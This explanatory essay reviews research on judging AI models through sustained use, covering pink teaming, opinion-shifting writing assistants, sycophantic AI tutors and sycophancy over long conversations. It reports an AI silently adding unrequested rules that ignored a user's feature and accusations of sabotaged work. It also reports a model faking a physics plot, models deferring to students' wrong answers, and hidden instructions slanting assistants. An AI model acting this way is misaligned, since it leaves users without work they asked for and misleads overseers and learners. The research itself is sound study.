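The manifesto *Pink Teaming* proposes that literary scholars, ethnographers, clinicians and anyone else with the patience for it study models through sustained close reading. It argues that red-teaming uses short, hostile episodes to look for rare failures, and interpretability studies a model's internal workings rather than its words, so neither follows what a model does with meaning over days of work. The name is modelled on the red and blue teams used in security testing.

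Some of its vows are good working rules. One is to take the same question to a different session and see what changes, as the scholar did with Herbert. Another, which applies to Schwartz's transcripts, is to check whether a model that concedes a point elegantly has changed its position or is only matching the user's rhetoric. Claude's "I cheated!" would be a real change if Claude then repaired the derivation, but only matching if it then invented another coefficient.

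The manifesto reports no observations, neither conversations with a model nor discoveries that red-teaming had missed, so it offers no evidence comparable to Schwartz's 110 drafts. It also offers no way for two readers to settle a disagreement. Suppose one reader decides that a model's apologies are honest and another decides that they are a performance. Under the manifesto's rule, each treats her own observation as the primary source until the consensus reveals what she missed, so both could follow the rule faithfully and never agree.

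Critics of poetry do better than this, mainly because they can all quote the same poem. Pink teamers could publish their transcripts, agree beforehand on what a second session would have to show, and ask strangers to repeat it. The manifesto says that nobody can pink-team a model "programmatically", which seems to rule out the easiest way of repeating a session. That may be right about reading a model, but checks on the reading could still be run programmatically.

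### How far to trust one observer

A dispute in November 2026 shows what happens without such checks. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that people using Claude for machine-learning research and product development accused it of working against them. Pietro Schirano, who has worked for Anthropic as a contract engineer, wrote that Claude would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said that Claude appeared to accept a feature based on users' skin-tone preferences, then silently added rules to ignore those preferences.

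Anthropic's spokesman denied any sabotage. He suggested that some reports reflected "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it sets itself during long tasks. He also said that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills while training Claude Fable 5.2. Schirano could therefore be right that the work was poor but wrong about why. His suspicion did have a precedent. In June the company had given Claude Fable 5 safeguards that reduced its effectiveness on some AI research without telling the user, and then apologised for them.

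Kozloski's log, if accurate, shows that Claude made a change and didn't disclose it, which is a failure of values on almost any reading. One observer is enough to show that this happened, but not to tell whether Claude was objecting to racial filters in particular or mishandling its own rules in general. Running the same job with a preference for hair colour would help to distinguish the two.

Selection affects Schwartz's account as well. Anthropic published it as one of the two pieces that launched its science blog, and a company is unlikely to open such a blog with a failed project. Schwartz had also publicly advocated for AI in physics. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), a physics blog post, mentions a talk he gave about a year earlier on AI and the future of physics, titled "10000 Einsteins". His report of failures is more credible because neither he nor Anthropic had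 much to gain from reporting a faked plot. But his account doesn't show how common such failures are. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions, and a few essays by well-known physicists are a tiny and unusual sample by comparison.

Announced successes can mislead in the same way. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and that nobody knows how much a skilled user steered the model. They gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with no human help. The best system solved 3% and the others solved none. Schwartz mentions that most of his attempts at ambitious problems with models now fail, and those attempts might contain more or less evasion than the one that worked.

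Hindsight is less of a problem for him than for most observers because he kept the drafts and quotes what Claude wrote at the time, but it still affects which suspicions he remembers. He reports the logarithm that looked wrong and was wrong, but no correct terms that he distrusted, so no one can work out how reliable his suspicions are. OpenAI's testers also didn't report the suspicions that turned out to be mistaken.

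Vanity can also mislead an expert. Schwartz found the faults in Claude's physics by checking it, but an expert has no comparable check on a model's opinion that her project is important, and she may want to believe it. Nothing suggests that Claude talked Schwartz into anything, but his enthusiasm shows in his numbers. He says Claude sped up his research tenfold. He also estimates that the paper took two weeks instead of three to five months, which is roughly six to eleven times faster, so he chose a figure near the top of the range.

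People who can't check the model's work at all are in a worse position. After von Hippel's guest post appeared, readers began sending him breakthroughs they had made with AI. His reply, *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong*, tells them that he is usually the wrong specialist to ask, and that not realising this is itself a bad sign. They are in roughly the position Schwartz was in on the third day, with a professional-looking draft, but they can't check it as he then did.

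The obvious remedy for relying on a single observer is to use several who can't see one another's marks. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested five AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions were still unpublished. About 30 expert referees graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The organisers published the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so readers can check the verdicts. But each system got one attempt at each problem and no further interaction, so the referees couldn't see whether a model would back down after an hour of being challenged.

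## Writing with AI suggestions and the writer's opinions

Schwartz could catch Claude's faked plot because the physics had a right answer. An opinion column doesn't have one, so a suggestion can be true, relevant and well phrased and still lead the writer to argue something she didn't intend to. A columnist who is undecided about rent control might stop typing to think, see a finished sentence appear at the cursor, and read it instead of thinking. She then only has to decide whether she can accept the sentence, rather than work out her own view. If she accepts it, she backs it up with an example from her own street, and by then the idea feels like hers, although the assistant steered her to it without making an argument.

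Experiments support most of this account. Nearly all of them studied ordinary users recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

### Assistants with a planted opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 American adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue either for or against social media. Whenever a writer paused, it suggested a continuation that the writer could accept word by word.

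If a writer argued strongly for one side, GPT-3 tended to continue in that direction rather than follow the intended slant. To maintain the slant, the researchers had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

A separate group of 500 people judged the finished posts. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average by about 0.29. Researchers often divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary:

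effect size d = difference between averages ÷ standard deviation = 0.29 ÷ 0.58 = 0.5

The shift was larger among participants who wrote quickly, some of whom may have accepted whatever the AI suggested. It was 0.38 among the fastest writers, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes.

The assistants changed people's opinions less than their texts. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the opposite direction (d = 0.19). The survey was part of the same short session, so it didn't measure whether the change lasted. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions went against their own view, only 30% of people found them unbalanced.

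Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University followed this up with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, using more contentious subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, both before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, who worked on both this study and the 2023 one, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

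The arguments in the suggestions don't seem to fully explain their effect on opinion. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that the suggestions moved opinion more than the same arguments did as a fixed list. Rahman and colleagues found something similar for values, which shifted more after a chat than after reading prepared considerations. The 2023 posts also support this, since they leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas gradual persuasion should have produced a growing effect.

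### Nineteen writers watch a replay

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens while people are writing. In the study, 19 people in the United States and Britain wrote about social media with a slanted AI assistant. Right afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session on screen, pausing at suggestions to ask the writer what they had been thinking.

Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had finished a thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one writer said. Most writers kept a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it or merely didn't disagree. They also admired the suggestions' prose, and some took its fluency as a sign of expertise. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

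After accepting a suggested sentence, writers trimmed it, swapped a word or added a personal story to make it their own, but usually kept its central idea. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up covering fake news and harassment because the critical suggestions "weren't wrong". Bhat and colleagues call this process "reactive writing".

The writers felt fully in control throughout. One denied any influence because he had rejected some suggestions. Another saw that she had moved away from her neutral starting point, but didn't mind because she could always have changed the text back. They could both reject any sentence, but had no say over which sentences they were shown. Two writers who disliked the favourable suggestions ended up arguing against them, and so still wrote about topics the assistant had picked.

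Bhat and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. A language model sorted the suggestions and the writers' text into 20 topics, such as addiction and loneliness. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that the writer added words of their own on it were 1.65 times as high. If 10% of people would have mentioned loneliness without any suggestion, odds 3.97 times as high would raise that to about 31%, and odds 1.65 times as high would raise it to about 15%.

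These ratios probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already starting to write about loneliness would have received suggestions on that topic. The comparison between groups is better evidence because the study assigned assistants at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction and bullying than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one devoted more to global connections.

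The median writer took a quarter of the essay's words from the assistant but finished only about 10% sooner. This also suggests that writers were judging suggestions for some of the time they would otherwise have spent composing.

### Ordinary assistants and the impression a writer makes

These assistants were all instructed to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistants in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Across three studies, 2,939 British adults wrote about political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. In two of the studies, a total of 11,091 readers rated the resulting texts.

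In the main study, each of 1,501 writers rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The writer could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion. Writers made edits only 23% of the time, and they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time.

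Readers, who didn't know AI was involved, rated both versions on 29 impressions of the text and its writer. AI assistance changed all 29. The table shows four of these changes alongside how acceptable writers said each kind of change would be.

| With AI, the writer or text seemed more | Change in readers' rating (points out of 100) | How acceptable writers found this (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
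| clear | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| politically extreme | +4.5 | 35.0 |

The writers also came across as more confident, more optimistic, less angry, better educated and richer. They generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their politics, emotions or background. Asking the model to improve a whole paragraph cut the average distortion roughly in half.

In just over half of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it expressed their views better than they could themselves. But Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made those impressions less accurate.

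In a second study, of 669 writers, pop-ups about how AI changes writing didn't reliably affect how often people edited or which version they preferred. About three-quarters of the writers saw a pop-up before they edited and again before they chose, and the rest saw none. Depending on the group, it said that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, that it tends to make writing clearer, or both. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the distortions probably doesn't explain the preference. That may go too far, since a person can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still not see where it has exaggerated in her own paragraph.

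They next tried to fix the models instead of the writers. A 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect. They then trained two reward models on the readers' ratings. One predicted how strong a stance readers would see in an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to predict how strong the writer's own paragraph would seem. The assistant drafted ten candidates, and the system compared each one with the writer:

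excess = (candidate's predicted distance from 50) − (writer's predicted distance from 50)

It chose the candidate with the smallest gap, penalising exaggeration more heavily than moderation. For example, if a writer's own paragraph would score 70, a candidate scoring 85 is 15 points too high and one scoring 72 is 2 points too high, so it would choose the second.

This cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, but writers then preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The new paragraphs also lost about a quarter of the improvement in clarity and confidence. Readers who find a paragraph more extreme tend to find it clearer and more confident too, so it is hard to make a paragraph less extreme without losing some of its clarity and confidence. A developer who chose between the two systems by asking users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, would release the one that misrepresents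 them more.

The distortions also affect readers. In further experiments, people trusted AI-assisted writers with slightly more money, and AI-assisted paragraphs changed readers' minds more than unaided ones did. This persuasive advantage disappeared where the AI had barely changed readers' impressions of the writer.

### A planted bias, a default style or an aim

The experiments with planted opinions reveal more about writers than about models. They show that a company or government could shift people's views by secretly adding an instruction to a writing tool. They show only that GPT-3 would follow such an instruction and that it otherwise tended to go along with the writer.

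Röttger's results are better evidence about expressed values, because nobody asked the models to exaggerate. Models from three developers distorted impressions by almost the same amount, which points to a default style that comes from how developers generally train assistants. Röttger and colleagues suggest that human raters reward answers that sound confident and well informed. The results show a modest priority, in that these models tend to favour polish when it conflicts with fidelity to the writer.

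The default style doesn't always make people sound more extreme. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them an assistant to use as they liked. Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those by people without AI, while light users' essays were much like unaided ones. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, and people with no strong opinion may be the most likely to hand over the whole essay, so the model may not have caused the neutrality. The two studies may also be consistent, if models state a view firmly when given one and hedge when given only a question.

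A model that aims at a particular conclusion would pull writers towards it whatever they believed at first. Comparing writers on both sides of an issue shows whether the model is doing this or has a style that amplifies whatever view it is given. The scores below are invented, where 50 is neutral and 100 is strongly in favour.

| | Supporter (own text: 70) | Opponent (own text: 30) | Average move towards support | Average move away from 50 |
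|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying style | 75 | 25 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull to one side | 75 | 35 | +5 | 0 |

The exaggeration Röttger and colleagues found is a form of amplification, but another experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues looks more like a pull in one direction. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and all moved the essays the same way, apparently towards support for the cars.

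The essays' meaning shifted even when the models were asked only to correct grammar. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the point. A measure of similarity in meaning showed that the essays moved together, but the evidence that they moved towards support is mainly examples like this one.

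Even if a model's suggestions consistently pulled writers toward one view, that wouldn't establish that the model aimed to persuade them, because a model trained on a lot of cheerful writing about technology would have the same effect. Better evidence would be a model that tried another way to reach the same conclusion when the writer resisted, but none of these experiments tested for that.

### Why every suggestion passes a harm test

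A suggested sentence saying that social media can expose teenagers to bullying is true, relevant and harmless, so a grader who sees only that sentence and the text before it should pass it. The grader should pass each later suggestion for the same reason. The bias is in which suggestions appear repeatedly and which never appear, so a grader can't find it by checking suggestions one at a time.

A tester could find a planted opinion without involving any writers by counting how many suggestions take each side. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the assistant's full-sentence suggestions took the intended side, so a sample of 20 would contain about 17 on that side. The harm test fails in this case because it scores one answer at a time, but a red team could easily score many answers together.

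Counting the suggestions that favor each side works less well when an AI amplifies each writer's own view, because the suggestions would be balanced overall. To detect this amplification, researchers need to know what each person would have written alone. Röttger and colleagues had each person write a paragraph first, and Abdulhai and colleagues used old essays and the writers' own revisions of them.

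Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, offer a way to do this when nobody copies anything outright. Their 47 participants, also from Prolific, wrote two pieces about an O. Henry short story, some with an AI suggestion on screen and some without. People writing about the same story will resemble any sensible suggestion to some extent, so the researchers also compared the unaided pieces with the suggestion that their authors had never seen:

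influence = similarity of aided texts to the suggestion − similarity of unaided texts to the same suggestion

People who had seen a complete AI answer wrote texts that were closer to it in wording and sentiment. This similarity doesn't show whether the influence was unwelcome, since some writers may have wanted to sound like the suggestion.

Developers could run much of this without recruiting anyone, by having each new model edit a stock of old human drafts. That would show how the model changes the text, but finding out whether it also changes the writer's opinion would still require real writers.

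### Whether expertise protects a writer

An expert might be harder to steer because she has usually formed a view before the first suggestion appears. Some evidence supports this. The one participant whom Bhat and colleagues describe as a trained writer was angry at the suggestions and typed fast to keep them from appearing. In Röttger's study, AI made the writers who sounded least confident seem 18.3 points more confident, and those who already sounded confident only 2.6 points more. Some of that gap would arise anyway, because people near the top of a scale have little room to rise.

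*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing experts and novices. Participants ranging from undergraduates to experienced researchers edited scientific abstracts for a mock conference, some written by a model and some by people. When participants didn't know which were which, they generally changed the AI text less, though those with PhD-level training edited it more extensively. The experiment measured editing, not opinion, and it may reveal little about whether AI suggestions steer writers' views, since Bhat's writers also reworded suggestions while keeping the ideas in them.

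Experts can also choose not to use their expertise. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine-learning conference, where a detection program had classed 21% of reviews as AI-generated even though the rules forbade this. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI review. The AI reviews scored papers a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. But a reviewer who has a model write the entire review may never have formed an opinion of the paper, so these differences may not show that the model distorted the reviewer's judgement.

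Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that spotting a bad suggestion and noticing a change in one's own framing are different skills. A neuroscientist can reject every comment a model makes on her grant proposal and still come away worrying about the problems it raised. He cites an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups equally, but unlike the students, the agents largely didn't admit it. The experiment is evidence about experts in general, not about AI, and Requarth says nobody has yet tracked scientists using AI in their own field to look for shifts in their thinking that they don't notice.

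Naaman told Science News that, as a precaution, he writes down his thoughts before asking AI for help. That should help him form a view before he sees a suggestion, but it may do less to protect the text. Röttger's writers all wrote their own paragraphs first and still chose the AI's most of the time.

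## Tutoring students who hold wrong answers

A homework problem usually has a right answer, so researchers can measure how far a model departs from it to please a student. Students are friendly users who want the session to go well, and they are often wrong because they are still learning. They may also like help that harms them, such as a finished solution that earns them marks on the homework but leaves them unable to solve the problem themselves in the exam.

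A tutor can fail a student who holds a wrong answer by telling her it is right or by giving her the right answer too early. The first is sycophancy. A grader looking for sycophancy would pass the second, because it doesn't flatter her or tell her anything false. The student is an ordinary user, and the expert is her teacher, who usually isn't in the conversation.

### When a student suggests an answer

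*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) ran a simple test of the first failure with simulated students. Five OpenAI models were given 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and could reply only with a letter. Except in a control version, each question came after a remark from a student, who either asked about a single option ("Is it...?") or said she was torn between two. Some remarks included the right answer and others only wrong ones.

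GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, answered 68% of the control questions correctly. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a right one raised it by almost as much. The difference in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was about 30 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 8 for GPT-4o. A student who already knew the answer therefore got more accurate tutoring than one who didn't.

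Some deference is sensible, since a student's guess is often better than chance. But GPT-4.1-nano sometimes gave the guess far too much weight. On one question it put the probability of the correct option, B, at 63.7% and of option C at 20.7%. After the student suggested C, the probabilities were 1% and 98.9%:

change in the odds of C over B = (98.9 ÷ 1) ÷ (20.7 ÷ 63.7) ≈ 300

That would be reasonable only if students were about 300 times as likely to suggest C when C was right as when B was right.

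Newer models still sometimes give in when a student pushes back. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in short scripted conversations where a simulated student stated a common misconception, the model replied, and the student pushed back. They scored the model's second reply in 2,268 conversations per model, across six subjects. Both models gave in about 14% of the time, but to different kinds of pressure.

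| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon that didn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appealed to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told she was wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A tactful correction can look like agreeing with the student, but it may be good teaching if a blunt one would make the student give up. Kasneci and Kasneci counted a reply as sycophantic only if it endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception. Even so, the two models they used as graders often disagreed. GPT-5.2 passed all its own replies, including 322 whose final label was sycophantic. It was nearly as lenient towards Claude's replies, so it probably had a looser standard rather than a bias towards itself.

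The researchers settled all 530 disagreements by hand and judged 520 of the replies sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both graders had passed and found 10 more. If that proportion held for all the replies both graders passed, the true rate would be about 23%.

A student can also be wrong to doubt her own correct work. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that support many bridges and roofs. The simulated student had solved the problem correctly but insisted that her friends, her professor and the answer key all disagreed, and demanded to know where her mistake was. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected her correct work in 1.6% to 50.0% of replies, depending on the model.

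When a student with a flawed solution simply asked "Is my work correct?", every model found the faulty step at least 90% of the time, so the models could check work well enough. But the experiment didn't include the same neutral question about correct work, so it can't distinguish deference to the student from a general habit of finding fault. An answer key that disagrees is also a fair reason to look again, although a model that had already solved the problem had good reason to keep its answer.

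### Homework scores and exam scores

These tests used simulated students, so they can't show whether anyone learned less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints rather than answers.

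An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the underlying scores. The table adds each tool's estimated effect to the average for classes without AI.

| Average score (out of 1) | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 0.284 | 0.421 | 0.645 |
| Exam, without help | 0.321 | 0.267 | 0.317 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores, so its safeguards prevented the harm but didn't produce any measurable learning. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

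Students most often asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", and it answered that question correctly only 51% of the time. Wrong answers clearly lowered students' practice scores but had little clear effect on their exam scores. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had mainly used the tool as a crutch.

The damage may build up over a much longer period. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students who chose their own AI tools. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Entrance-exam scores took about two years to show the full drop, which was 18% for college and 24% for high school. The study wasn't randomised, so some students may have taken up AI when they were already losing interest in their work. But AI users who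 spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, which suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work.

Open access to AI doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen group use ordinary chatbots. That group scored 7.2 points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things, while about 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated the essays this 9% produced with AI 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better. Because these students were few and chose how to use the tool, the comparison is weak evidence about the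 cause.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest and most encouraging trial, which covered 7,200 students. Instructors built AI tools for their own courses, and classes were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. But the tools ranged from exam practice to role-play, and the trial was too small to show which of them worked.

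Satisfaction in end-of-term course evaluations didn't detectably change (−0.11 standard deviations, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so the gain would not have been visible from those evaluations. Similarly, the Turkish students didn't notice their loss.

Students can want guidance from a tutor in general but still ask for the answer when they are stuck with ten problems to go. In the survey *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), only 3.0% of 330 students wanted an AI tutor to give them the correct answer directly. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) found that students rated feedback as more helpful when it guided them to the next step than when it only identified their mistake. The Turkish students who typed "What is the answer?" were a different group, but they might well have expressed the same preference in a survey.

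### Five weeks with an AI teammate

In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) tracked students' opinions of an AI teammate from week to week. They put 48 undergraduates into 17 teams. Each team solved problems with the AI, called Alex Ivy, in a weekly group chat of about ten minutes. For nine teams, Alex was a "Cognitive Agent" that questioned the group when it agreed too quickly. For the other eight, it was a "Supportive Agent" that drew in quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but couldn't propose solutions or evaluate ideas. The analysis covers the first, second, fourth and fifth sessions because a technical fault affected the third.

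After each session, students rated how helpful Alex had been and how well their team had worked together. Only the teamwork ratings crossed over during the study. In the table, g is an effect size in standard deviations, similar to d.

| Students' rating | Higher in the first session | Higher in the fifth session | Size of the pattern (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the AI | Cognitive | Cognitive | g = 1.57 (0.48 to 2.66) |
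| Quality of teamwork | Cognitive | Supportive | g = 1.30 (0.25 to 2.35) |

After one session, the Cognitive Agent was better on both measures, so a developer who stopped testing there could reasonably have dropped the Supportive Agent. Testing only the fifth session would have shown that the Supportive Agent's teams worked together better, but not that they had started out behind.

To check whether the crossover could be chance, Nixon and colleagues shuffled the two role labels among the 17 teams 10,000 times. A pattern as strong as the real one appeared in about 1.5% of shuffles. That is fairly good evidence for such a small study, but the intervals are wide, and the researchers tested the idea on the same data that had suggested it. They had also made the same revisions to both agents after the first session, and these could have helped one role more than the other.

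It is also unclear whether the Supportive Agent contributed to any improvement. Some students called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader", and the teams that found their agent least helpful improved most in teamwork (a correlation of 0.64). Shared frustration with the agent may have brought those teams closer. The teamwork scores were also students' opinions, so the study doesn't show that either group learned more.

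Still, students rated the Supportive Agent less helpful in every session, even though its language was much more positive. This is evidence against the idea that people simply prefer whichever AI is warmer. Students also rated their agent higher in sessions where it wrote more. If they use ratings to reward the amount of help they can see, a tutor that holds back for their benefit will tend to get lower ratings.

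### A value or a missing instruction

GPT Base may have given out answers because GPT-4's training favoured pleasing a student in the moment over helping her learn. But it may also have lacked an instruction to withhold them. Its system prompt said to act as a tutor and help the student solve the problem, which is compatible with solving it for her. Some users do want just the answer, such as a nurse who asks for a dose conversion, and a request doesn't always show whether the user wants an answer or a hint.

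One way to find out is to change the system prompt. GPT Tutor used the same model with a prompt that told it to hold back answers, and most of the harm disappeared. The prompt also contained correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the trial can't isolate the effect of that instruction. Contractor and Reyes reviewed six experiments that encouraged students to use the same tool more as a tutor, either by changing the model's prompt or by guiding the students. Later test scores rose in four. In one of the other two, students whose tutor was designed to guide them gained no more knowledge than those who used plain ChatGPT.

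An explicit ban on giving answers tests only whether a model follows rules. A better experiment would tell the model why giving the answer might do harm and let it decide what to do. The figures below are invented.

| Added to "You are a tutor" | Model A gives the full answer | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| "The student has a closed-book exam on Friday" | 15% | 85% | 85% |
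| The same, plus "Give hints, never the full answer" | 5% | 5% | 60% |

Model A mostly lacked information. Once told about the exam, it puts learning first without being given a rule. Model B does so only when told how, which suggests that learning carries little weight in its answers by default, though it will follow instructions from a teacher who cares about learning. A developer who tried only the first and third prompts couldn't tell the two models apart.

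Model C keeps giving answers despite the rule. Li and colleagues interviewed an instructor who had the same problem with a tool: "I changed the prompt several times, but it kept giving out details". Model C may be strongly inclined to satisfy whoever is asking, or it may be bad at writing hints that don't reveal the solution. An instructor could check by asking it to write three hints for her own use, with no student in the conversation. If those hints are good, lack of skill probably isn't the explanation.

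The truss experiment needs a similar check, because its prompts contained no tutoring instructions. Some models rejected up to half of the correct work. Researchers could instruct those models to confirm correct work even when a student doubts it. If the rejections mostly stopped, the models would have needed only a clearer description of the job.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, 2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested a specially trained tutoring model with 165 students in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors read every message before it went out and rewrote any they wouldn't have been happy to send themselves. They approved 76.4% with no more than two characters changed. The other 23.6% may be more useful for studying values, because each rewritten message shows both what the model would have told the student and what an expert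 thought the student needed.

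## Changes in a model's answers as a conversation grows longer

Most of the tutoring tests used invented students, whose conversations ended after a few messages. A real student may keep one chat open for weeks while she revises essays, plans meals and complains about her flatmate. By then the model's context contains many details about her and every answer it has already given. Even without an attack, its next answer may differ from the one it would give a stranger.

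### Two weeks of students' conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges put everyday questions to GPT-4.1 Mini for about two weeks, each in one continuous conversation. The students were regular chatbot users, not experts assessing a model's work. They asked an average of 90 questions each, on topics including recipes, code, coursework and stress. The conversations averaged about 34,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and ranged from about 4,400 to 116,000.

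The researchers then tested whether these conversations made models more sycophantic. They measured what they call agreement sycophancy by giving five models ten personal disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o graded the answers and matched the majority of three human labellers 81.5% of the time.

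Each model answered under four conditions. In the baseline, it saw only the dispute. In the other three, the dispute followed the student's real conversation, a memory profile summarising what that conversation revealed about the student, or a synthetic conversation of the same length. ChatGPT generated the synthetic conversations, which covered factual questions and writing tasks and contained nothing about the student.

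| Model | Sycophantic answers, no context | Change with synthetic conversation (points) | Change with real conversation (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | no clear rise | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear rise | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | no clear change |
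| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |

Real conversations made four of the five models more agreeable, though the rise was tiny for Claude Sonnet 4. Synthetic conversations raised agreement in GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini about as much as the student's own conversation did, so much of the effect in those models can't come from what they had learned about the student. How well a model had understood a student's personality also made no detectable difference to how much it agreed.

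In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because the long synthetic conversations were also full of obliging chatbot answers, which a model might imitate. Replacing the conversations with equally long text that has no such answers, such as bus timetables, would help separate the effects of length and imitation.

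The figures for Llama 4 Scout call for some caution because long prefixes often made it produce gibberish, and the researchers had to drop 55% of its synthetic conversations and 38% of the real ones. All the real conversations also contained GPT-4.1 Mini's answers, so the other models were continuing from answers they had not written.

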